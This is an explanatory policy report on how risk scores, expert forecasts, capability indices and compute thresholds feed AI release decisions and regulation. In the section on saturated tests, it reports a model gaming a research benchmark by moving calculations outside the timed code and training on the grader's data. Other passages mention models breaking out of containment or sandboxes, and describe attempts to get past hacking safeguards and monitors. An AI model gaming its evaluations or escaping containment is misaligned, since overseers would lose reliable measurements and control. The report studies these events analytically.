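Choosing 58.1% of flaws at random would catch about 58.1% of the exploited ones, and choosing 15% would catch about 15%. CVSS did better than random choice, so severity is somewhat related to exploitation. But EPSS caught as many exploited flaws as the first CVSS rule with about an eighth of the work. Its probabilities also closely matched the observed frequencies. For example, attackers tried to exploit roughly 30% of the flaws with a predicted chance of around 30%.

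Allodi and Massacci (2013) reached a harsher conclusion about severity scores in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*. They compared exploited flaws with similar ones that attackers had left alone, using the method that researchers had used to link smoking to lung cancer. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because its CVSS score was high reduced risk by a negligible amount. Fixing flaws for which demonstration attack code existed was somewhat more effective. Fixing flaws for which criminals were selling attack tools was much more effective still, with a reduction in risk that they compared to that from wearing a seat belt.

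The third version of EPSS uses 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including 15 from CVSS, the severity score, as well as published attack code, the software's maker and mentions on social media. Information from a score that forecasts poorly can therefore still contribute to a good forecast, if there is outcome data to work out how much weight to give it. The first version used only 16 pieces of information and was far less accurate. Much of the later improvement came after more organisations shared records of attacks.

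A more recent test suggests that forecasts about new flaws are much less reliable. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores that flaws had 30 days after publication and excluded any that the US government already listed as exploited. They assumed a defender could examine 5% of the rest, and counted how many of the flaws chosen by each score joined the government's list over the next 180 days. Of the flaws published between mid-March and the end of 2025, 40 joined the list. Choosing by EPSS would have found 16 of them, and choosing by CVSS five. Of those published in the first quarter of 2026, 11 joined the list, and EPSS would have found three and CVSS four. A random choice would have found about two of the 40 and fewer than one of the 11.

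The 2026 result depends on very few flaws and on how the researchers broke ties. Hundreds of flaws shared a CVSS score of 9.8, too many to fit within the 5%. Depending on which ones a defender chose, CVSS could have caught from one to five. In the 2025 group, choices among tied flaws filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places, but even the luckiest choice would have caught only nine. Levels such as OpenAI's "Critical" have the same weakness, because when several models reach the top level, an official needs another reason to treat one more strictly than another.

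In each period, more than half of the newly listed flaws were outside both selections. The government's list is also incomplete. Jacobs and colleagues found that it contained only 5.9% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in December 2022, so a flaw that Martinuz and Ceravolo counted as harmless may have been exploited but never listed. They also used an older version of EPSS, and the version available since June 2026 may do better.

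*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) criticises EPSS because 22.4% of the flaws on the government's list had no EPSS score before their exploitation became known, and only 8.3% had ever scored above 0.9 by then. The missing scores are a limitation, because EPSS can score only published flaws and attackers sometimes find a flaw before it is published. The low share above 0.9 is less damaging, because defenders who act on every flaw scoring above 0.088 do not need to wait for a score of 0.9.

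Many defenders now combine severity with evidence about attackers. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) proposes treating a flaw as urgent only if it has a CVSS score of 7 or more and is either on the government's list or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. The rule uses CVSS for what it was designed to measure, how bad an attack would be, and uses the list and EPSS to judge how likely an attack is. On 28,377 flaws, the rule caught 85.6% of those that security companies had reported as exploited and reduced the urgent work by about 95%.

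### Where the parallel with AI breaks down

The main obstacle to building an EPSS for AI models is a shortage of outcomes. The third version of EPSS drew on 6.4 million observations of attempted exploitation, involving 12,243 flaws. There are only a few dozen frontier models, and hardly any recorded harms of the kind that would justify keeping one from the public. EPSS can also be wrong one month and improve by the next, whereas the consequences of releasing an AI model may take years to appear.

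The selection problem is also less severe for software flaws. EPSS is trained on data from sensors that record every exploitation attempt they recognise, even if it fails or the target does not have the flaw, so fixing a flaw does not remove the evidence that people tried to exploit it. AI developers could likewise count the misuse attempts that their safeguards stopped. But people without access to a restricted model cannot try to misuse it, and people who expect a refusal may not try.

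An attack on a software flaw often has a recognisable pattern that the sensors can detect. But a fraudulent email may look the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so investigators often cannot tell whether AI was involved, let alone which model. EPSS also forecasts ordinary events and gives no special weight to the rare attack that shuts down a hospital, while decisions about frontier models are often mainly about such rare events.

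### Asking experts to turn a benchmark into a probability

Because there are too few recorded outcomes to learn from, researchers have asked experts to estimate how capability relates to harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, did this using Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Their scenario was a criminal group attacking a large American company, and they asked about one step of the attack, creating and installing malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. For each of five puzzles, the experts estimated how that chance would change if the group had a language model and that puzzle was the hardest it could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these puzzles.

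Seven experts finished the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The remaining estimates implied a 30% to 35% chance of success with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

The experts had worked in two separate groups, which disagreed on the hardest puzzle. Three experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and two in the other gave 38% each. The average is 58%, which is not close to any of their estimates. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from a capable model. The second thought that isolated puzzles don't represent real malware development well, because it involves many connected problems. The members of each group had discussed every puzzle together, and one expert wrote of changing approach as a result, so the five estimates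 are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

Benchmark scores cannot settle a disagreement about whether such scores matter. Trials that measure how much a model helps people could do more to settle it, and Murray and colleagues recommend them for this reason. The estimates by Murray and colleagues assume that the attacker already has access to the model, so they leave out safeguards, and cover only one of six parts of the scenario. If the chance of success at this step rose from 25% to 58% and nothing else changed, expected damage would rise 2.3-fold. But AI could also affect the number of attackers, how often they try and how much they steal.

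A larger study later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), also covered those factors. It modeled nine different attacks, and in seven of them estimated damage was higher with the AI of the time than without it. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the attacks. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates at scale, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. The language models tended to predict less harm than the people did, especially for more capable AI, so they may not be a safe substitute for human experts.

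The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they say they would have liked to calculate risk directly from capability but had to rely on experts to link the two, as the nuclear industry does.

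### How much a virology test raised estimates of epidemic risk

The best-known estimates concern biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They asked for the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments.

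Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study. The experts therefore badly underestimated the pace of AI progress. They may still have been right about what the test result would mean, but they were considering something they thought was years away when it had nearly arrived.

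Other answers make the fivefold rise harder to interpret. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That is slightly lower than the estimate for AI matching the virologists on the test, even though making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about one. The difference is small and may be noise, or it may reflect that a model that matches top virologists might also help trained scientists. The experts may also have treated the test as a sign of powerful AI in general. If so, an official should be cautious about raising the estimated risk fivefold whenever a model passes the test.

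In the same study, assuming half of non-experts could make influenza, the estimated risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers took measures against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. This comparison is probably more useful for policy than either number alone, because an expert who is generally too pessimistic or too optimistic will often be so in both estimates.

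GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the same kind of risk into steps. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with around 10,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the rise in probability gives about two million deaths per epidemic, though most years would have none. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar central estimates, with wide uncertainty.

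### A forecast that researchers could check

Nobody can check these estimates of epidemics soon, but a follow-up study checked forecasts about an earlier step, whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the trial with beginners in a biology laboratory were known. The median forecast was that 27% of beginners with AI and 12% of those without it would succeed at the three core tasks. In the trial, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it succeeded.

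The virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the AI group, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 16%. There were so few virologists that the gap between the groups could be partly luck, but it is a reason not to assume that the people who know a subject best are also best at forecasting it. In the two surveys, forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did and to help beginners much more than it did. Policymakers who relied on both forecasts would have been unprepared when AI passed the test, and would then have overestimated what passing it meant for beginners.

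Before they saw the trial's results, the 77 forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The earlier panel had predicted that the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which it had already done by the time of the newer survey. The two panels were different, and the newer survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised its estimate if anything. Perhaps the second panel trusted safeguards more or gave less weight to the test.

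The forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. An official whose limit was 0.1% a year could find many experts to support either decision. After learning the trial's results, the 65 people who answered again lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so part of this agreement may be conformity.

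### Weighing records against estimates

Outcomes would accumulate too slowly to show which estimate of epidemic risk is right. If the true annual risk were 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97%. If it were 1.5%, the chance would still be 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 200 such years to make the higher figure implausible by the usual statistical standard, and AI and its safeguards would have changed completely by then.

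*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces modern risk estimation to a 1975 study of American reactors, which broke a possible catastrophe into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. Engineers can observe pumps and valves failing even if they never see a meltdown. Jackson and colleagues warn that this method works less well for AI, because AI can fail in ways nobody thought to list. After a workshop with 22 experts, they listed checking the estimates as one of the field's unsolved problems.

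Parts of the chain from score to harm can still be checked. The laboratory trial tested one part, and misuse reports could help test others, such as how many people attempt an attack and how often safeguards stop them. A developer could ask forecasters to predict these figures before releasing a new model, then compare the predictions with what happened. The comparison would also show whose estimates deserve more weight. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory results put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18% before seeing those results and 0.10% after, about half the whole panel's estimate. Predicting a laboratory trial well is only modest evidence that someone can forecast an epidemic, but officials have even less evidence of skill for most of the people whose estimates they have to use.

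## How AI developers have used capability scores in release decisions

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used a general capability index only to check whether AI had begun to speed up the company's own progress in building AI, not to forecast harm in general. The index had risen unusually fast, but Anthropic concluded that the rise did not cross its danger threshold. It still withheld the model from the public because of what the model could do to real software.

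### Anthropic's version of the Epoch index

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One risk it covers is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, producing better AI that speeds it up further. A model crosses the policy's threshold for this risk if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling its pace.

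To measure the pace of AI progress, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one ability score. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks appear in both the public and internal data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's. Outsiders can apply the same method to public results but cannot recalculate Anthropic's scores.

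Anthropic treated the index as a way to rule out acceleration by AI. The company reasoned that AI cannot have sped up progress if overall progress has not sped up. A speedup would need further investigation, because extra staff, better tools or more computing power could also explain it.

The reassuring half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose human research alone would have slowed to half its earlier pace because the easy ideas had run out, and AI made up the difference. The index would keep rising in a straight line, even though the pace was double what it would have been without AI. This is a realistic possibility. In September 2026, Anthropic described its use of recent models as "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress".

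### A ratio between 1.86 and 4.3

Anthropic plotted the scores of its record-setting models against time, using each model's best-performing configuration. It then chose one model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

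The company compared growth before and after each of the three preceding models and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slopes are almost the same, so the ratios differ almost entirely because the later slopes do. Only two months of data followed Opus 4.6, and over that period an error of two points in one score changes the slope by 12 points a year. The ratio of 4.3 is therefore mostly due to one unexpectedly good model.

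To calculate the error bars, Anthropic recomputed the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that contained 95% of the results. The range for Mythos Preview was wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Even so, the method probably understates the uncertainty. Any two random selections of 80% share at least three-quarters of their benchmarks, so their results vary less than results from entirely new sets would. In the simplest case, where the benchmarks are independent and count equally, the ranges would be about half as wide as they should be.

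Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio changed. It then refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time. If every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out, the bend at Mythos Preview would have meant little.

The company reports that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed data, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and the method. It also says that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The checks support the claim that growth sped up more strongly than any estimate of how much. This is a problem for a threshold of about 2 because the estimates fall on both sides of it.

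### Four reasons for not treating the bend as a crossing

The index had not ruled out acceleration, so Anthropic needed other evidence about the cause. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

The most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people behind the advances Anthropic could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, although it gave external reviewers more information. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. The same mistake would have led Anthropic's researchers to overstate AI's contribution, but pride in their own work could have led them to understate it.

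Anthropic also pointed out that the index measures only past progress. Earlier models helped build Mythos Preview, so growth up to its release cannot show how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors. For the same reason, a straight trend would have offered no reassurance about the new model, which limits the index's value as a safety test.

The third argument was about productivity. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company later described the survey as an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses. Anthropic argued that progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

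A simple formula shows how much depends on this estimate:

increase in progress = (increase in productivity)ᵉ

If a 40-fold gain in productivity is needed to double progress, then e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. If e were 0.4, a fourfold gain would speed it up by 74%, and a gain of less than sixfold would double it. If e were 0.5, Anthropic would already have doubled its rate of progress. The company did not publish the value it used, so outsiders cannot tell how close it thought it was to the threshold.

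Finally, Anthropic investigated early reports of major discoveries by the model and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought. In some cases, the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. The company acknowledges that it concentrated on positive claims. Investigating only claims of large contributions can lower an estimate of AI's role, but it misses any contributions that people overlooked.

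Together, these reasons make an AI-driven doubling by April unlikely. Outsiders can fully check only the argument about timing, because it is a matter of logic. For the other reasons, the public has to trust a company that has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Saturated tests and staff judgement

Anthropic had previously used a set of automated research tasks to rule out the danger that a model could accelerate research, because a model that failed them was unlikely to do so. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them. In one task, models had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Among the tasks Anthropic reported, it clearly fell short only in building a compiler, where it passed 77.2% of the complex tests against a threshold of 90%.

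The model also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. It moved calculations outside the timed part of a program, and it trained a forecasting model on the data that the grader used. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the scores. It still published the results to compare models, but no longer used them to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. By September, Anthropic had stopped running the tasks.

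Anthropic then relied more on its staff. In a survey of 18 people, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not follow up. The sample was also so small that, even if it had been random, as many as 27% of all staff could have agreed that the model could already replace such an employee.

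Anthropic based the decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and observed their work. The officer concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. For example, Anthropic described a session in which the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Examples like this are good evidence that the model could not work alone as a senior researcher, but weaker evidence about how much it could speed up a team that knew the model's faults and corrected them.

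An external test had more mixed results. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. They also found that the model judged its own ideas poorly, and warned that the results of this task were unusually easy to verify. Anthropic said it was less confident in its overall conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

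### The trend after April

Later scores mostly support Anthropic's decision. In June Anthropic scored its next frontier model, Mythos 5, at 161.29 and Mythos Preview at 158.91, a gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks, or about 14 a year. In September it scored Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 and revised Mythos 5 to 159.46, a gain of 2.5 points in 12 weeks, or about 11 a year. Both rates are close to the rate before Mythos Preview and far below 29 or 67 points a year.

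The intervals around these scores are 7 to 11 points wide, so the rates are rough. The revision also lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, nearly as much as the gaps between models, although the model had not changed. Still, if the April jump had started a feedback loop, later models should have moved further from the old trend. Anthropic now thinks the jump shifted the trend upward once and did not permanently speed up progress.

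More of the evidence about AI's contribution has become private. In June, Anthropic said that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling, but it withheld most of them for competitive reasons. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability from the results, but thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In its August risk report, Anthropic mentioned early signs of possible acceleration but removed many of the relevant measurements from the public version.

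By November the conclusion was harder to defend. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed the threshold. He cites a METR report estimating that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. If the estimate is right, AI had nearly doubled the pace of research there only months after Anthropic's index had shown no further acceleration.

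### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic formally assessed that catastrophic risks remained low, and it states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access because of separate evidence about cybersecurity.

Standard hacking tests were no longer much use because the model solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic used, in all ten attempts. The company therefore had it attack real open-source and closed-source software. With little human guidance, the model found new flaws and, in many cases, exploited them.

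Anthropic ran a more controlled comparison using flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Models received examples from 50 groups of crashes and had to develop an attack that could copy a secret file. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the later Opus 4.8. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those flaws. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox.

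External testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though nobody was defending the network. The model failed on a simulated industrial system. By June, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that the model completed what was probably the same simulation in three of ten attempts, so it would have been a mistake to rule out that ability in April.

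These tests gave Anthropic a specific reason to delay a public release, since defenders needed time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. They also helped the company decide to give access first to organisations that maintain important software, a choice it could not have based on a rise in a general index.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June Anthropic released a model that was better at hacking than Mythos Preview, in two versions with identical weights. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and gave vetted cyber defenders Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just expanded its programme for defenders from about 50 organisations to roughly 200.

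| Release in 2026 | Anthropic's index score | Public access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 158.91 | None | Mythos Preview for cyber defence |
| June | 161.29 | Fable 5, with extra safeguards | Mythos 5, initially for cyber defence |
| September | 161.98 | Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards | Mythos 5.1 through verification programmes |

The score rose slightly between April and June, while access became much wider. Both June versions had the same score because they were the same model. Anthropic's decision therefore depended on safeguards and on who would use the model. It said in June that its safeguards had become strong enough for a general release.

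Fable 5 has two layers of protection against being used for hacking. A monitoring program examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the request. If the request is blocked, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the hacking test ExploitBench. They took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so Fable 5 may have done some useful work for an attacker before then.

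Supporters of deciding by scores could argue that Anthropic should score what each user receives. Fable 5 would then score about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, and the decision to release it would match its score. This is a sensible way to test a product, but the score is valid only while the safeguards work, and someone who stole the weights would have the full abilities of Mythos 5.

The evidence on the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get around similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two methods that worked on single hacking tasks, but none that worked across most of them. However, contestants could not automate their attacks through the usual software interface, as real attackers would. Within hours, the UK AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about hacking. About two days later,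 it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one.

Anthropic has since widened access further. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users look for flaws in source code. Business customers can also use Claude Security, a product that scans code with Mythos 5.1, without direct access to the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, the requests that Fable 5.2 no longer blocks are mostly harmless. But weaker safeguards would also block fewer requests, so the drop is not enough to confirm this.

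Version 5.2 is again one model with two levels of safeguards. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%. Over seven months, Anthropic's models became better at finding flaws and more people gained access to them.

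### Two decisions from 2025

Anthropic had used capability tests more cautiously in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help, but it activated the protections because it could no longer rule out the possibility.

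One piece of evidence was a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, a 2.5-fold difference. Writing a plan is much easier than producing a working weapon, so the result could not show how likely an attack was. But the protections still allowed a general release, because they were filters aimed at weapons of mass destruction and tighter security for the model's weights, which most users would hardly notice. When a precaution affects users so little, being unable to rule out a danger is a good enough reason to adopt the precaution.

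Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to do what a skilled attacker might do with them, because users could retrain the models and OpenAI could not take the weights back. Its researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and gave it tools such as web browsing for the biology work.

The altered model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below the "High" danger level in both fields. It was only slightly more capable in biology than other models with public weights. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

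This was a much better test for an open release than testing the unmodified model, because it accounted for changes users could make later. But it could only cover the training methods that OpenAI knew about in 2025. Comparing the model with other public models can also miss gradual increases in danger. If every developer publishes a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase can become large without any single release looking unacceptable.

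### Capability thresholds in the current frameworks

In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed how the company uses thresholds. Earlier versions required it to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular safety level. The company must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now gives more weight to an overall risk assessment that also covers safeguards and likely attackers. This approach fits the evidence better but makes the company's decisions harder for outsiders to check.

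The thresholds can also change. In April, Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups develop new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The company admitted that many models already met this threshold if it was read very literally, because they made people more productive in general, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, the threshold required a model to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts.

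Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, although it thought the model could materially improve a well-resourced team's chances of developing such a weapon. That is hard to distinguish from significant help. The new wording is clearer, but the company adopted it when its models were close to the threshold, so the threshold was not much of a fixed public standard.

Anthropic restricted advanced biology research in Fable 5 even though it had decided that the model was below the revised threshold. It also restricted hacking, even though it had placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two risk tiers for hacking. These precautions make the change of wording less worrying, but the company chose to take them and could choose differently next time.

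OpenAI attaches firmer obligations to its capability levels. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High", and also during development for one that reaches "Critical", the highest level. Astra reached "Critical" for cybersecurity in 2026, yet OpenAI planned to release it with restrictions. The level determined which protections had to be in place before release but did not decide whether the public would get the model.

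## Laws and export rules that use computing power as the score

Most AI laws with a numerical threshold use training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Laws in California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Export rules mostly restrict chips and score them by speed.

### How to estimate training compute

For a language model of standard design, a short formula is enough:

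training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words that it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the European Commission, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

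6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

This is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. In another of the Commission's examples, training used 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, or 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 can in theory do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so the chips in this example would have run at about half their peak speed.

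Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, warn that complex designs make compute harder to estimate. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while wrongly counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

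The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model whose training slightly exceeded the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains why lawmakers like computing power as a measure. There are fairly well-established ways to calculate it, developers can estimate it before training, and companies that run computing facilities may be able to check it. Benchmark results come after training, and user numbers come later still. This difference in timing matters most for rules about how developers train models, because developers cannot follow those rules if they learn only after release that the rules applied.

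### The EU AI Act step by step

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models have to keep technical documentation, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act adds safety duties only for models with "systemic risk".

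The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice when they commit computing resources to the main training run.

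The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer can argue with its notification that the model is an exception, either because it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models or because it does not pose systemic risks for other reasons. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the computing threshold, so a developer cannot delay them by submitting a weak argument.

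This right of rebuttal matters because the presumption rests on two assumptions, that more compute brings more capability and that more capability brings more risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. On that reading, a developer could concede that its model is among the most capable and still show that it does not meet that definition.

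The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability
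- the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU are registered users
- the number of registered end users

Only one of these criteria concerns compute. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

A model above the compute threshold can still go on sale. Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including with deliberate attacks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The FLOP count alone would not be grounds for removing a model from the market.

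### A threshold the EU has not moved

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the changes did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and requires the Commission to change it when necessary to keep up with the technology.

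Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany had asked by 2025 for a higher EU threshold for "systemic" AI models, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 tens of models were likely to cross the existing threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it.

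In its early enforcement, the Commission has asked about outcomes, which a FLOP count cannot show. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) describes requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models broke out of containment. The Commission asked whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The compute threshold helped to establish which companies had to answer.

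### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws impose their fullest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

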